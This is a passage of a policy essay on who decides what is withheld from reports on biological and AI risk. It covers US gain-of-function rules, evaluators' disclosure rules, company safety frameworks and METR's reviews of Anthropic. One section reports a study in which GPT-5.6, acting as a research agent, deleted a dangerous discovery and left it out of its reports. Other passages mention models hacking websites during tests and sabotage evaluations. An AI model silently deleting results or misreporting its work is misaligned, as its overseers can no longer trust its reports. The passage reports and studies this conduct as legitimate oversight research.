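The NIH reviewed 785 of its projects under this policy and flagged ten, seven of them on influenza. Requiring authors to show their papers to the government before publication risked bringing ordinary university research under export controls. Foreign scientists in the same laboratory might then need a licence to see the results.

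In October 2014 the Obama administration suspended funding for some gain-of-function studies, which give a pathogen new or stronger properties. More rules followed, including one for potential pandemic pathogens. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) eventually acknowledged that these rules together covered only a small part of the relevant research.

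A revised policy in 2024 divided risky research into two categories. The first covered experiments that used listed pathogens or toxins and had dangerous outcomes. The second covered research expected to create or use a pathogen with pandemic potential and make it more threatening. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules within months to replace the policy. Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed by September without any new rules.

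The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who unexpectedly get a forbidden result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

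The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider special review procedures for such papers, and it directs authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. It doesn't give any official a new power to veto papers. It does, however, tell research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, laboratory security or confidential business information. An institution can therefore cite this instruction to protect commercial secrets as well as to prevent public danger.

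Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this one relies on broader judgements of risk, as Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* explains. Scientists can easily see what a list covers, but a list misses dangers that nobody thought to add. In 2001, for example, researchers working on pest control accidentally made mousepox, a virus of mice, able to overcome vaccination. Judging each project by its risk could catch such a case, but scientists may find it hard to predict what officials will forbid. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules consider the wording too vague.

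Each agency also still has to write detailed instructions for the policy. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, while NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120 days. The research suspended under the executive order stays suspended until the instructions and the review body are in place.

AI evaluations mostly fall outside these rules. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless the research involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. It applies once federally funded researchers plan to make a dangerous agent that was designed with a computer's help. If a company privately tests whether its chatbot can guide someone through work on a pathogen, the policy does not require it to show anyone the results. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

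### Three audiences for AI test results

AI companies and evaluators have therefore written their own rules. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposes sorting the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers by audience.

The first tier, which is public, includes the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations. For example, a company might publish a sample test question with the name of the virus removed.

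The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other AI developers. This tier includes the full threat model, a detailed account of how an attacker could use an AI model to cause harm. For the most severe threats, the forum would keep even this account mostly private.

The third tier is for the few people who need the information to act. If testers find a specific way to make a model give out hazardous information, they should tell its developer and perhaps a national security agency. They can tell more people once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months. This resembles coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, but the wait is much longer.

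The tier that information belongs in can also depend on the result. Some experts told the forum that a company claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should publish more evidence, so that readers can check the claim. If the model has the ability, the company may keep most of the details private and publish only an overall level of risk. The public then gets less evidence about alarming results than about reassuring ones. Withholding details may be right for a recipe, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the company has judged the risk correctly. The forum does not specify who assigns results to tiers or who decides whom to trust.

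The forum's experts disagreed about whether companies should publish their elicitation techniques, the methods that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Many favored publication, but others feared that it would teach people how to misuse a model, so the forum put the details in the second tier. STREAM, the reporting standard introduced earlier, calls for these details in the public report.

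For details too sensitive to publish, STREAM relies on the statement from an independent third party described earlier. McCaslin and colleagues flag the items most likely to need such a statement, but developers may use one for any detail they reasonably believe the public should not see, so they still make the first judgement about what is hazardous. The arrangement works best if the third party sees everything it asks for and can write a critical statement.

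Other items in STREAM rarely pose such a problem. A report should describe which results would count for or against a dangerous capability, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant. A company can usually disclose that its experts disagreed without revealing anything about a pathogen.

### SecureBio's rules for its own reports

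SecureBio, an outside evaluator that tests AI models for biological risks before release, has published the rules it follows in every assessment. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard shared by several evaluators. Two of SecureBio's staff also helped write STREAM.

SecureBio withholds material that is hazardous or that is protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses BioTIER's "refusal set", a collection of material that a model should decline to provide. It can also consult people from universities, civil society and governments, either alongside the set or in place of it. A fixed set makes it harder to call a finding hazardous merely because it is inconvenient, but it may not cover new dangers, and then SecureBio has to rely on the people it consults. SecureBio does not name these people in its rules or explain what happens if they disagree.

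AI developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal. They cannot remove anything to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. This power is narrower than a general right to redact, but someone still has to decide whether a passage contains a real trade secret.

When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It does not promise to identify who asked for the removal, so readers may not know whether it was a company or a biosecurity expert.

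Several other rules make the results more trustworthy even when the questions stay secret. To catch contamination, SecureBio keeps one set of questions entirely to itself and compares a model's scores on that set with its scores on the others. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to do better on particular tasks. It reports when it had too little access to judge a model properly. It discloses who paid for each assessment and publishes its own report where it considers disclosure appropriate, so the company's account need not be the only one.

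### The Meselson Center's scoring system

The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the research organisation RAND, also has to decide which of its own research to publish. Atanda and colleagues developed a procedure for this that begins before a project starts. As evidence that published science can help attackers, they cite an al-Qaeda leader who began an anthrax programme in 2001 after reading Western biomedical literature, though al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack.

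The lead researcher first spends about half an hour answering ten questions about what hazardous information a project might produce, who might misuse it and what good it could do. If the project goes ahead, the researcher answers 16 more detailed questions within eight weeks, then answers both sets again at the end in case the results were unexpected. Researchers skip most of this process for projects with no apparent hazard.

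The questions produce two scores from 1 to 5, one for the likelihood of harm and one for its severity. A grid combines them to suggest one of four outcomes:

1. Proceed without restrictions.
2. Publish the results without hazardous parts, such as methods or data.
3. Do the research but share the results only with people who need them.
4. Do not do the research.

In one worked example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity. The grid's recommendation for those scores is to publish the results without the methods or the sensitive data.

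The scores look more exact than they are. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall into the same category, although the second is a hundred times larger. For an unlikely catastrophe, that difference could matter more than anything else on the form. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and advise special care with such cases.

The centre's leaders make the final decision. When a hazard is new, severe or hard to judge, they can consult a Biosecurity Review Board that includes outside experts, but its advice isn't binding. The centre's situation differs from SecureBio's because the centre is reviewing its own research and no AI company is waiting to read the report. Its leaders could still want to publish an impressive result or avoid a controversy. Atanda and colleagues suggest publishing anonymised cases or statistics about past reviews, which would let outsiders see how often the centre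 withholds something.

| Rules | Who judges the hazard | Who gets the sensitive part | What the public learns about the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not specified | Trusted networks or the few people who need to act | No notice specified |
| STREAM | The developer at first | An independent third party | That party's statement |
| SecureBio | SecureBio, using BioTIER, outside advice or both | Not specified | Whether the conclusions depend on it |
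| Meselson Center | The centre's leaders, sometimes with a review board | Selected people who need it | Perhaps anonymised cases or statistics |

Sharing details with only selected people is still the difficult part, as it was for H5N1. One expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even when only people who need it are supposed to see it. This is a problem for any arrangement that sends hazardous details to a public institute. Keim's other suggestion, setting a release date, has had little influence so far. The forum gives 12 months as an example for weaknesses in a model, but neither SecureBio's rules nor the Meselson Center's framework sets a date for reconsidering what they withhold.

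## How AI companies decide what to reveal about their own models

An AI company that tests its own model usually hopes to sell it, so it has more to lose from a bad result than SecureBio or the Meselson Center does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding how to respond. The frameworks give some detail about who approves a model, but much less about who may remove information from the report on it.

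### From the test team to the public report

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models together, while system cards come out with individual models. The report sets out the test results, safeguards, remaining risk and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk.

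Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence, and the company usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

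Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to keep it to its public mission, learn of the decision afterwards and normally have no vote on the report. However, both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the same risk.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who approves redactions to the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report as a whole, so they presumably approve the redactions too. Anthropic lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for removing material, and states that the list is incomplete. The legal obligations include contracts with other companies, so Anthropic can create a new reason for secrecy by signing a contract.

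Since July the policy has required Anthropic to disclose that each redaction exists. The company aims to add a brief reason, but warns that in many cases the reason will be very general. Different readers get different versions of the report:

| Reader | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report, internal comments and any outside comments | Approve the report |
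| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The approved report and internal comments | Vote in special cases; the trust can also request an outside review |
| At least 200 employees | The unredacted report | Raise concerns |
| Other staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report | Raise concerns |
| Outside reviewer, if there is one | The report with only legally necessary redactions | Publish a review that also judges the redactions |
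| The public | The redacted report | See that something is missing, usually with a brief reason |

Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full text. Anthropic narrowed access because it is growing and thinks some information that matters to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share so widely. Employees who object to a redaction can report it as a breach of the policy, anonymously or by name, and at least one person who can receive these reports is an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's control. But a breach would be hard to show because the policy's list of permitted reasons for redaction is open-ended.

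Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that a report is that heavily redacted. A report could therefore leave out nearly all the evidence about biological weapons without triggering a compulsory review, as long as it covered no model that crosses that threshold, though the trust could still ask for one.

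The 2025 versions of the other two frameworks were less specific. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee made the decision. A board committee oversaw the process, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, its results and its reasons for releasing a model, but it could redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. The framework did not name anyone who had to approve these changes.

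Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 did not specify who made the final decision on risk. It left approval to the appropriate governance bodies and gave three internal councils as examples. The company aimed to tell government authorities if a model posed a serious risk that had not been brought under control. The framework included no similar aim for informing the public and did not say who would decide what the public saw.

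### What each company reports about cyber

Redaction matters only if a company reports on a danger at all. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software is among the most alarming results Anthropic has published, yet the company's policy has no threshold for cyber capabilities. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's latest risk report has no chapter or rating for cyber either, although cyber incidents prompted much of its content.

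Anthropic instead published its cyber scores and methods for Mythos Preview in a separate technical article by Carlini and colleagues, which left out the details of unpatched flaws. The article disclosed a lot, but no cyber threshold in Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish another for its next model.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which is no longer its newest model, covers the model's cyber capabilities. Its main conclusion is that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI also shows how performance changes as the model reasons for longer. To test the safeguards, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. That figure doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain.

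OpenAI also uses its main conclusion to justify giving many people access to the model, arguing that defenders can repair their systems before attackers catch up. This may well be right, but OpenAI wants to release the model and also chose the conclusion and the evidence for it, so readers have good reason to want the detailed results too.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1, also an older model, acknowledges some concerns related to losing control of the model but has no substantive analysis of that risk. Redwood also found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed whether misalignment could spread while a particular model was in use. Readers have to notice such omissions for themselves, whereas a redaction can leave a visible mark.

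### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the company's models and practices as of 15 July. For each type of danger, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they behave, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains.

Some of what Anthropic revealed was embarrassing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The gap affected 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic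 retroactively raised its February rating for that danger from "very low" to "low" as well. The rating readers saw in February was therefore too optimistic, because the company itself did not know about the problem.

The report also described two models that the public could not use. Anthropic called the stronger one Model 2 and tested it on CoBench, where a model has to find the causes of problems that had come up in the company's own research and that its staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Outsiders learn something from these scores that they could hardly have learned otherwise, but they would struggle to check what the scores mean because the questions come from inside Anthropic.

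Anthropic marks its redactions in several ways. The contents list of the February report includes "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic removed even the appendix's title, so readers know that something is missing and roughly where, but not what it was about.

In another of its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic says it removed text that would either increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". This is more explanation than most companies offer, but the statement covers all the redactions at once, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular missing passage would have helped an attacker or a competitor.

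Anthropic has used almost the same wording about redactions since its pilot risk report in 2025. For the pilot, it gave all the redacted text to its own Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). In the later statement, Anthropic promises the text to "some external reviewers". METR notes in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that, for the February 2026 report, it saw five passages that the public did not.

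The trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust should request one at least next time. Anthropic did publish a review by one of its own Claude models. That review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest.

That review contains the most specific public complaint about a redaction. Anthropic had removed its entire account of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether the company's models are aligned. Claude argued that the company could have published a more abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Claude also wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full evidence supported, and that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating.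 The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

Claude's suggestion is practical. A company that withholds the full account of an incident can usually still describe the kind of behaviour, how serious it was and how the company responded. Such a summary would protect a technical secret while letting readers judge how worried to be. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the complaint, but it did not disclose the incident itself. A model that Anthropic trained, however frank, is also a weak substitute for an outside reviewer.

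Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents, in which, by Mowshowitz's account, models under test hacked real websites. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote that the company had not fully answered his questions. He wanted to know which models and what period the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now say that there were no other incidents. He also requested the prompts and asked what the models' written reasoning showed and how close one model had come to obtaining funds.

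Most of these details are ordinary evidence about a test. The prompts and reasoning might reveal an attack method, but the dates and model names would hardly help an attacker. Without the dates and model names, a reader cannot tell whether three incidents in 141,006 runs is a low rate across all of Anthropic's testing or a figure from only a small part of it.

Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic because it had volunteered so many of its mistakes, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, similarly argues that risk reports make the company more transparent but still depend largely on what it chooses to report about itself.

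### How independent researchers score the frameworks

Other companies promise less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, the supporting passages from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so others can check all 780 judgements.

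Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to how new the field is. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and its score applies to the older version.

The criteria for transparency belong to a category called risk governance, which also covers decision-making, audits, board oversight and company culture. The median score in this category was 20%, while combining the companies' best practices would have earned 75%, the largest gap in any category. This suggests that companies could improve their governance quickly by copying one another. The category score is only a rough guide to how firmly companies have committed to sharing results, because a company could have a strong board and still publish little.

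Most of the frameworks left it unclear who has the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a related role, and the other eight companies scored zero on this point. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might otherwise ask why a result was never made public.

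The wording was also often loose. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores involve subjective judgement and measure what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do. A company with a weak framework could publish excellent reports, but it could also stop publishing them without breaking any commitment.

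### Results before and after safeguards

Accurate scores can also mislead, depending on which version of the model the company tested. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block harmful answers. If the finished product gives no useful help with a pathogen, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and refuse to share it. The second case is much more worrying if someone gets around the refusals or steals the model.

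Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore want companies to test and report both versions. The test before safeguards estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access to the model. The test afterwards shows how well the protections work. Four combinations are possible, and they call for different responses:

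| | With safeguards, the model refuses reliably | With safeguards, the model still helps |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability without safeguards** | Likely safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe now, but the company needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability without safeguards** | May be safe to offer online with restrictions; the company must protect the weights from theft | Unsafe to release until the safeguards improve |

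A reader who sees only that a model refuses reliably cannot tell whether it belongs in the top or bottom row of the table. This matters most when a company plans to publish the weights, because users can then remove the safeguards through further training. Even if the model stays on the company's servers, a refusal test cannot cover jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, so it shows only the least that an attacker might achieve.

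When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025, they rarely found test results for models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models for weapons knowledge, but did not say how often that version refused and gave no results with the safeguards in place. Google reported results only for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, although a Google service let customers retrain two of the Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the training data. Meta summarized its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence and did not say there which version it had tested.

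Companies often train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so an unprotected version may not exist until they make one for the test. Publishing scores for both the protected and unprotected versions could also help attackers. They could see from a large gap that a jailbreak would be worth the effort, and from a detailed breakdown which subjects to try.

Bowen and colleagues address this by proposing different disclosures for governments and the public. Companies would have to give approved government bodies the results from before and after safeguards were applied. The public would get less when security required it, but would at least be told whether the model had crossed a defined threshold. That seems a reasonable minimum, provided the company specifies which version of the model it tested. Naming the version poses no security risk, and even an exact score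 is hard to interpret without it.

### When the model withholds the finding

All these rules depend on a person seeing the finding before anyone decides what to do with it. That may no longer happen as companies let AI agents run research and write up the results. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested what four models do when they have a dangerous finding themselves.

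In the scenario, each model was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organisation and could send no other message. According to the prompt, such reports often leak to the military. The prompt contained no warning that the discovery was dangerous and no mention of weapons or misuse, so the model had to recognise the hazard itself.

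The discoveries came from mathematics, biology and physics. Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three others from the same field. The experimenters varied only the main finding. They used eight main findings in each field, five of which were dual-use. One of the dual-use findings was a fast method of factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it deleted the result and didn't report it. In one mathematics episode, the model erased the only copy of the factoring proof, then wrote a report that covered only the routine results. In another report, however, it described the factoring result, warned that it undermined the security of RSA and recommended giving it the highest priority.

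The other three models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and always reported the deletion when they did. Such a report amounts to a simple redaction statement. The organisation loses the result, but it knows the result existed and can ask what happened to it.

The percentages do not predict how often a model would hide a discovery in a real laboratory. The scenario was invented, and a model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that believes the situation is real. The prompt also encouraged secrecy. It described a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime, so deleting it might prevent the harm permanently, whereas someone else would soon find most software flaws. The model could not warn a trusted person privately, because reports often leaked and it had no other way to send a message. A fairer test of the model's judgement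 would give it a secure channel and check whether it used that channel.

Even so, the behaviour would be a serious problem in a real evaluation. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that a misaligned system could manipulate the evidence about its own safety. GPT-5.6's omissions could also leave gaps in the evidence, even if the model only meant to prevent harm. The chief executive would then approve a report without knowing that results were missing, and outside reviewers would see no redaction to question. A company could reduce this danger by storing an agent's results where the agent cannot delete them, but someone would still have to compare those results with the report.

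## What outside evaluators are allowed to publish

When a company reports on its own models, it can leave out a bad result without anyone outside noticing. An outside evaluator that has seen the underlying evidence would notice, but the agreement it made with the company before starting work may not allow it to tell anyone. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025 and has publicly described many of the conditions of those reviews.

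### What the agreements cover

An evaluator can only report on what it sees, so a company that limits access also limits what the evaluator can publish. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests, starting in early December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit can request more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Because a refusal can keep information out of the report without any redaction, Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

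Confidentiality terms cover the material the evaluator does see. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own staff. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a code name. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means few of their colleagues can question the work.

The company normally reads a draft before publication and can correct mistakes, supply more evidence or argue. A draft of METR's first review of Anthropic listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with the company's reasoning, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic dealt with some of the problems between the two versions, and that some in the final list were new. A comment period should lead to changes like these, but readers normally see only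 the final list, so they cannot tell whether the company fixed a problem or persuaded the evaluator to drop it.

The strength of a redaction right depends on what the company may remove and on who has the final say if the evaluator objects. SecureBio lets developers remove only confidential business information. Other agreements let the company remove anything that is not already public, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside the company.

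A veto right gives a company even more control. Anthropic held one over a review that METR published on 20 October 2026, but made no redactions. This is mildly reassuring, though when a company holds a veto, readers see only the reports it decided not to block.

Finally, the evaluator needs the right to disclose that something is missing. METR now puts a short redaction statement at the top of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had removed anything important to the conclusions. Readers can therefore treat the published argument as more or less complete.

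Evaluators sometimes withhold results without any involvement from the company that made the model. MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, chose to withhold its own detailed jailbreak results. A redaction statement is just as useful in these cases, because readers who see a gap will otherwise tend to blame the company.

### METR's first reviews of Anthropic

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low sabotage risk, which is the risk that a misaligned model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some unpublished test data, and interviewed key staff. It then agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low.

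METR judged the redactions on four points:

1. What kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much.
2. Whether the company's stated reasons were sound.
3. Whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency.
4. Whether any missing passage mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how model generations differ, and how its internal research was going. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers could trust that the rest of the text was intact. METR also agreed that the redacted material was either open to misuse or commercially sensitive, and thought publishing it would have done little for safety.

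METR recommended one change, which was to summarise the non-public information Anthropic had relied on to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4, but it did not publish the estimate. It also added some details about how Opus 4.1 differed. METR's view that the findings applied to Opus 4.1 rested partly on redacted information, so readers cannot fully check it.

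METR had also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, because its assessment would fail if they were false. METR could publish the questions but not Anthropic's answers.

The next review, in March 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions and the reason Anthropic gave for each. Four were labelled "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's operational security. So at most one of the five redactions concerned danger to the public.

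METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It thought the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. None of the missing material had much influence on METR's conclusions, and this matters more to a reader than whether every label was exactly right.

Besides the redacted material, the public could not see Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions from METR. METR did not examine whether those answers belonged in the company's report, and some became public only through METR's review. For example, Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.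 This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments had undetected problems.

In another case METR dropped an objection. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models had, and METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained the cause privately. The published review records that the explanation satisfied METR but does not include it. METR at least marks such issues as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can find each place where the argument depends on something unpublished.

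Anthropic changed its report while METR was reviewing it, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, each with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see whether Anthropic's edits changed METR's opinion, which they could not have seen from a single final review.

Up to this point METR had broadly agreed with Anthropic, which left open what would happen when it did not. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section on automating AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The review is good evidence that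 an evaluator can publish an unwelcome verdict while depending on the company for access.

The same case shows why counting redactions can mislead. In an updated version of the review, METR notes that the section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. Yet the section relied heavily on evidence that was never public, including Anthropic's own tests of research ability and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had summarised this evidence rather than publishing it with redactions, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A reader could more easily have checked the sabotage report, which had five visible redactions.

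### Employee-like access

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR staff received company hardware and desks and could use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic gave up any veto over their analysis but kept the right to require narrow redactions.

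Anthropic likened the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank examiners work for a public authority and have legal powers, while METR's rights come from an agreement with the company it is examining. Anthropic does set conditions for independence, including that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company. Its other evaluators, who include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

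### The November 2026 assessment

Two months before that announcement, METR had started a much larger project to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models might progress faster than anyone can check the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and that their time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

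METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR is funded by donations, though it depends on companies for access.

METR's main estimate, published on 5 November, is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about that too. Other causes had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

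The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave METR results from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which METR said may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Someone with only the index could reasonably doubt that the true figure was close to two.

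Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this METR assessment, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Its report included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been redacted. METR says the table and notes in the text together account for every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This is much better than a general warning, because readers can look up which parts of the argument have no published support.

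One such part concerns whether AI research will keep accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Further acceleration depends on such obstacles, for example a shortage of computing power, so outsiders have a conclusion on the most consequential point and very little to test it with.

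Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the index does. That may be right, since METR called that evidence the most informative it had. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. If so, a different team with the same documents might have reached a somewhat different estimate. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts need to look at ambiguous evidence.

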